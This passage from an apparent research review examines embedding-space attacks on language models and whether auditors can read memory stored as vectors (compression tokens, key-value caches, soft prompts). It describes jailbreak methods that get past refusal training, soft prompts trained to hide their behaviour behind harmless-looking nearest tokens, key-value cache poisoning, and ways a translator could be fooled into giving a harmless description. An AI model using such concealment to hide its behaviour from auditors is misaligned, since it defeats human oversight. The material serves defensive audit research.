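The pattern makes sense given what each word attack changes. GCG adds a suffix but leaves the request unchanged, so the input still contains the wording that the vector training protected. PAIR and PAP rewrite the request, which moves it far outside the protected region. The low figures came with a drop in Zephyr's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. The score fell from 98.8 to 50.0 with vector training and to 74.0 with the mixture.

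Hu and colleagues express the same idea as a formula. Training of this kind tries to minimise

E[ max L(x + δ) ]

where the average E is over harmful requests x, and the maximum is over small changes δ to their embeddings. A better vector attack improves only the maximum. If the training set contains no requests in the past tense, or none in a less common language, then the average leaves them out, and a stronger attack on the existing requests won't help. Such simple rewordings do still get past models with this training.

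To fix this, they use the diffusion model to write more requests. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective for each, and ran vector attacks around all 1,600. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. They also prove a limit on how far the training objective can be from the true risk, but this limit depends on how closely the diffusion model matches real language, which nobody can measure directly.

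These results also mean that a failed embedding attack doesn't show that a model would resist every word prompt. Soft prompts include every word prompt of the same length, but only in the positions that the attacker can change. An attack that adds vectors to a fixed request never tries a different wording of the request. A model could resist every such attack and still answer the same question in the past tense.

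## Memory stored as vectors and what an auditor can read

Some systems store vectors as memory and keep them much longer than an attacker keeps a soft prompt. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length, so developers replace old text in long documents and conversations with a smaller number of vectors. Anyone can read a memory stored as text, but to check one stored as vectors, an auditor has to translate it into words or find a test that needs no translation. Embedding-space attacks give some reason to distrust the translation.

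### How a system keeps memory as vectors

Of the ways to store memory as vectors, compression tokens are the most similar to soft prompts. An encoder, often a copy of the language model with some extra training, reads a passage and outputs a few vectors, which the model later receives in place of the passage's token embeddings. Kuratov and colleagues review several such systems. One called ICAE leaves the main model frozen and replaces about four tokens with each vector. Gist tokens shorten prompts by up to 26 times with minor losses in performance, and 500xCompressor reaches 480 times with a substantial loss in quality. If the system has to recover the text exactly, encoders typically fit no more than about ten tokens into each vector.

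A system can also save its attention states. At every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token: a key, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is what they receive from it. Saving these vectors in a key-value cache lets the model continue from the text, or start a new task on it, without processing it again. The KV-Distill method shrinks this cache by up to 100 times with negligible loss on question answering.

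Continuous reasoning steps are a shorter-lived kind of memory. Many models generate intermediate steps as text before they answer, and that text becomes part of their input. A design called Coconut instead feeds the model's final-layer vector directly back in as the next input, so the intermediate work never becomes text.

Vectors can store skills in a similar way. Berthon and colleagues add their trained soft tokens to the model's vocabulary, so users can prompt the model to sort numbers "using" the new token. The prompt then contains a readable name for the skill, but the name may not describe what the vector does.

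### Fitting a text into one vector

Encoders seem to leave most of a vector's capacity unused. Kuratov and colleagues measured that capacity by optimising a separate vector for each text instead of using an encoder. Each text took up to 5,000 steps and between about a dozen seconds and 20 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas an encoder only has to process the text.

They tested 14 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the longest texts that ten of these models reproduced with over 99% accuracy, and how much information the vector supplied about the books.

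| Model | Books (tokens) | Random words (tokens) | Information supplied, books (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 |
| OPT-1.3B | 128 | 116 | 713 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 128 | 141 | 740 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 |
| OLMo-1B | 384 | 249 | 1,901 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 512 | 288 | 1,600 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 512 | 382 | 1,835 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 |
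| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 |

The book passages were tested only at fixed lengths, and the next length after 1,568 tokens was 2,048, so the limit for the largest Llama may be somewhat higher than 1,568. Vector size explains only part of the variation between models. Six of them use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but their limits on books range from 128 to 512 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better pre-training allows newer models to use more of the space. Mamba isn't a transformer, so the effect doesn't depend on attention.

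Part of the limit on books comes from tokens the model would have predicted without the vector. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vector added about 1,094 correct tokens to these. The Llama models had probably seen the books in training, but this didn't seem to help, since they had the same limits on recent fan fiction.

The number of tokens a model can reproduce grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, and Kuratov and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce *The Hobbit* from 128. The vectors use fewer input positions than the text, but a single vector takes up more disk space than the text it reproduces.

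An auditor can read the text stored in such a vector by running the model from it, but the printout shows only what the vector does with nothing after it. In Fort's experiments, one set of vectors could force different outputs in different contexts. In principle, someone could therefore make a vector that prints a harmless page when an auditor runs it alone but does something else when placed before a particular question. A vector can also have effects that nobody intended and that can't be learned from the printed text. Tarasov and colleagues' vectors reproduced their texts perfectly but damaged the model's performance on other tasks.

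An auditor can't identify a memory vector by looking it up in a list of known ones. Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors for the same 64-token passages many times from different starting points, and two vectors for the same text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. When they tried vectors on the straight line between two vectors for the same text, the model made errors in every case they examined. An encoder gives only one vector per text, so its outputs may be more orderly.

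### Soft prompts that round to unrelated text

Rounding each vector to its nearest token usually destroys an attack, but it might still give an auditor some idea of what a vector is for. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested this by training soft prompts to do one task while their nearest tokens spelled out something else. They minimised

task loss + γ × (distance from the chosen text's embeddings)²

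where the squared distance is averaged over positions and γ, usually 0.01, sets how much the distance matters. The model was GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and the tasks were five kinds of text classification. They chose 62 texts that had nothing to do with these tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text.

The table compares these prompts with soft prompts of the same length that Khashabi and colleagues trained without the distance term. The last column measures how many words of the rounded prompt match the chosen text, where 100 is a perfect match.

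| Task | Accuracy without the constraint (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Relative loss (%) | Match with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

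One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews about as well as an unconstrained prompt, and its nearest tokens were a line of C++ code. Constraining the prompts so that their nearest tokens correctly described the task did not help, as the average loss was still about 1.5%.

This is possible because each token is surrounded by a region of infinitely many vectors that round to it, and a small move within that region can change what the model's later layers compute. It failed only for very short prompts, as four vectors were too few to match the text and keep the accuracy. The loss in accuracy also shrank as the models grew. On two-class film reviews it was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. These models are tiny by current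 standards, but the trend gives no reason to expect rounding to work better on large ones.

Khashabi and colleagues describe a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt discriminates against a minority group, but the company reassures customers by showing them that the prompt's nearest tokens describe a fair ranking. The experiment shows that this deception is feasible for anyone who can train the prompt. However, it tested only one method of translation, and the prompt was deliberately optimised against that method. Khashabi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether a better method could give a faithful description.

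Another approach is to make prompts readable during training. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, using two searches over word prompts. One of these, PEZ, rounds to real tokens at every step. On yes-or-no reading questions with a small T5 model, it reached 38%, the same as no prompt, while a soft prompt reached 62%. These two figures add up to 100%, so I suspect that one prompt made the model answer "yes" every time.

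Patel and colleagues had clearer results with RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to find a word prompt for a small GPT-2. Its best five-token prompt for film reviews was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", with 81% accuracy. When they also rewarded prompts to which a larger GPT-2 assigned high probability, the search returned "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and accuracy fell to 71%. The new words are more common but no more related to film reviews, so people can't always tell what a prompt does by reading it, even when it is made entirely of real words.

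### From attack vectors to memory

These results suggest an argument against relying on translated memory:

1. Memory vectors enter the model where attack vectors enter.
2. Vectors that enter there can control the model in ways that no word prompt of the same length can.
3. A translation of the memory into words may therefore leave out part of what the memory makes the model do.

Compression tokens that replace token embeddings enter the model at the same point as an embedding-space attack. Saved attention states enter at every layer, like the prefixes that Li and Liang found more effective than input vectors alone. But a shared entry point shows only what a vector in that position could do, and isn't evidence that the vectors in a particular memory do it.

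Counting establishes the claim about control for long random strings. The claim's weak point is the phrase "of the same length", since an auditor has no reason to limit the description of a vector to one word. In Kuratov and colleagues' experiments, the most information that a vector supplied about books was about 4,900 bits on average. A description could hold that much in roughly 290 arbitrary tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary, or in a few pages of ordinary prose.

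It is harder to tell whether a translation could have the same *effect* on the model. Showing that every translation must leave something out would require a version of claim (b), that no word prompt of any practical length produces the behaviour. Nobody has proved this for the memory of a trained language model. A given translation may surely leave something out, but so may any summary, and this is useful to know only with a measurement of how much is missing.

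A description of a memory vector may tell a person what the memory is for but, when used as a prompt, fail to make the model behave as it does with the vector. A description may also work well as a prompt but mean nothing to a person, as with "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". An auditor mainly needs the description to be informative to people, but most experiments measure how well it works as a prompt.

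### Where a memory comes from

The most important objection to the argument is that compression tokens normally come from an encoder that developers train to preserve a text or support correct answers, not to break refusals. A vector that broke refusals by accident would probably be rare, and the success of deliberate attacks is weak evidence of how rare.

The text an encoder read is also an obvious translation of its memory. If the encoder always gives the same output for the same text, an auditor who has the text can run the encoder again and compare the result with the stored vectors. A mismatch larger than rounding error would mean that someone had replaced them. This check matters because the gap between ten tokens per vector and 1,568 leaves plenty of room for a substituted vector to carry something the encoder would never have put there.

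The check doesn't show that the memory has the same effect as the text. Compression loses information, and an encoder could turn a strange document into a vector that affects the model more than the document would. Soft tokens that store a skill are harder to check, because they come from gradient descent on many examples and have no single source text. The closest equivalent is the training set, but retraining from another starting point might well give a different vector.

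An auditor checking saved attention states needs their whole history, because the text the system kept may not show what caused the model's behaviour. The saved states for a passage depend on everything the model had read before it. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, report that misleading influence from earlier text can persist in a reused cache after the system has discarded that text, with attack success rates of up to 79%. Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, changed the saved states directly and steered the output of Qwen 3 models while the visible prompt stayed the same.

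These attacks are the most direct evidence for the audit argument because they act on a kind of stored state that real systems reuse. However, they target saved attention states. Someone attacking an encoder's compression tokens would have to work through a much narrower channel, unless they could overwrite the vectors.

### Asking the model to describe a vector

A language model must make some use of a soft prompt to follow it, so the model may be able to help describe the prompt. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a method for this called InSPEcT. They run the model on the soft prompt and copy the model's internal states at one layer. They then give the model a list of short task descriptions followed by placeholder tokens, and replace the placeholders' states with the copied ones. The model continues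 the list, ideally with a description of the soft prompt's task.

Ramati and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, using four of the five tasks from Khashabi and colleagues' experiment. The best descriptions named every class label, as in "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" for the news prompt. Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompt got better at its task. They left TREC out of the main results because the prompts' accuracy and descriptions were both poor.

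On five-class film reviews, the descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". The soft prompts being described also did poorly at separating "great" from "good" and "terrible" from "bad", so the descriptions may have been accurate accounts of incomplete prompts rather than failures of the method.

Ramati and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that nobody had intended the soft prompt to learn, which are closer to what an auditor wants to find. They used SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in which certain words are misleadingly associated with certain answers. They asked the model which features the soft prompt used. When the reply contained one of these suspicious words, the model's predictions tended to be biased towards the associated answer. When it didn't, the predictions were unbiased on average, but individual prompts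 could still be biased in either direction. A reply without a suspicious word therefore doesn't show that a particular prompt is unbiased. The test also relied on a published list of suspicious words, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have.

Another difficulty is choosing the layers. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, point out that most pairs of layers give nonsense, and that Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 pairs to try. They chose the pair whose descriptions best matched the true ones on training tasks. An auditor can do the same with soft prompts whose purpose is known, but cannot be sure that the chosen pair will also work for a prompt whose purpose is unknown.

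### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B to translate soft prompts directly into text. Each training example paired a soft prompt of 20 vectors with a written description of its task. They trained one translator on thousands of small classification tasks and another on a more varied set of 539 tasks, including summarising and writing questions.

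On new classification tasks, the first translator named 80% of the correct labels on average, while InSPEcT named none. For a soft prompt for sorting sentences about medicines, the translator listed four of the five types correctly and added "antiseptic", which wasn't one of them.

For the varied tasks, Kongsomjit and colleagues used each description as a prompt and measured how closely the model's outputs matched the correct ones. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The translator's descriptions scored 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's. The researchers had picked the best of ten descriptions for each task by trying them on training examples, which an auditor may not have.

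The true task descriptions also scored far below the soft prompts, and a quarter of the translations did at least as well as the true ones. The 68% is therefore not a measure of how much of the soft prompts' content the translator missed. Much of the gap must come from things that the task description doesn't mention. Some of these may be trivial, such as answering with one word instead of a sentence, and others may be important, such as which features of the text decide the answer. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to describe the task but not how the soft prompt solves it, because the training descriptions never covered that. This omission matters to an auditor because a prompt that ranks applicants unfairly would differ from a fair one in how it solves the task.

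On about 16% of the varied tasks, the translation worked less well than a generic prompt with no information about the task. The failures are also hard to spot. Given a soft prompt for sorting film reviews into five classes, the translator described the task fluently and specifically but entirely wrongly, as sorting texts into invitations, requests for retweets and information. InSPEcT's failures are easier to notice because they are often obvious gibberish.

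All of these were ordinary soft prompts, trained only to do their tasks. Khashabi and colleagues' method suggests a harder test: training a soft prompt both to do its task and to make the translator produce a chosen harmless description. A translator is a neural network that takes vectors as input, so there is little reason to assume that it would resist such training. Success on ordinary prompts is therefore evidence about a translator's accidental errors, but not about whether it would reveal deliberate concealment.

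### How much of a description comes from the vector

A good description of a vector may depend little on the vector itself. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) shows how to check this in models that find objects in images. In its method, the model writes descriptions of the objects it should detect while a soft prompt is active, then summarises them into a word prompt. That prompt scored 12.5 on mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, which tied with the strongest method for searching for word prompts directly.

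The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so the vectors contributed only 0.3 points. They contributed 4.1 points on aerial images, where the underlying model was weak. Without this control, a reader could easily have credited the soft prompt with the whole score. A translator of memory needs the same control, because a model can describe a vector convincingly by guessing a plausible task, without reading the vector.

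### Reasoning in vectors and answering in words

Continuous reasoning steps offer another way to estimate what is lost when a model reasons in words, since the same model can run with vectors or with ordinary tokens. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that vectors have a theoretical advantage in checking whether one point in a network can be reached from another. A two-layer transformer with continuous steps can do this in a number of steps proportional to n, the size of the network, compared with n² for ordinary tokens, because one vector can track several routes at once.

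Butt and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. At each reasoning step, the models averaged all the token embeddings, weighted by the models' probabilities, instead of picking one token as an ordinary model does. Random noise added to this average varied the reasoning, so that reinforcement learning could reward the lines that led to correct answers. This method allowed hundreds of continuous steps, whereas Coconut's training method had been limited to six.

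They then ran each trained model in several ways, with and without continuous steps. Training with continuous steps and running with ordinary tokens worked best. These models did about as well as conventionally trained ones with one try at each problem, and better with 32. Adding continuous steps to a conventionally trained model did not help.

Switching the models from vectors to words didn't make them worse, which is evidence that, for these models and problems, the vectors carried little useful information that words couldn't. It also suggests that developers who want readable reasoning could train a model with vectors and then run it in words.

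The result doesn't extend easily to other kinds of memory. A weighted average of token embeddings is much more restricted than a freely optimised vector, and the added noise would blur any finely tuned message. The system also computes the weights, so an auditor could read each step as a list of tokens with their probabilities, whereas Coconut's vectors come with no such list. Butt and colleagues also cite research which found that models given these mixtures mostly rely on the single most likely token, in which case replacing the mixture with that token would lose little information.

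### Tests that need no translation

An auditor can also skip the translation and test what the model does with the memory in place. For a compression token, the auditor can compare the model given the memory with the same model given the original text. If the two give nearly the same next-token probabilities across many questions, reading the text is a reasonable substitute for reading the vector. If they differ, the auditor can examine the questions on which they do. Repeating the comparison with the translated text in place of the original directly measures how much of the memory's effect the translation leaves out.

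Such tests can miss behaviour that the sampled inputs don't trigger. In Khashabi and colleagues' example, the customers try the ranking prompt on a few applicants and miss the discrimination because none of the applicants belongs to the affected group. A memory that changes the model's behaviour only after one particular phrase could pass thousands of tests. An auditor with the weights can search for such phrases by holding the memory fixed and optimising the words around it, but a search that finds nothing again supports only claim (c).

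Even unreliable descriptions are still useful here because they suggest what to test. If InSPEcT's output for a ranking prompt mentioned applicants' names, an auditor could change the names and see whether the ranking changed. The conclusion would then rest on the test result rather than the description, so a wrong description would only waste some time. A description that sounds harmless doesn't suggest anything to test, and it is a poor reason to stop testing a memory of unknown origin.
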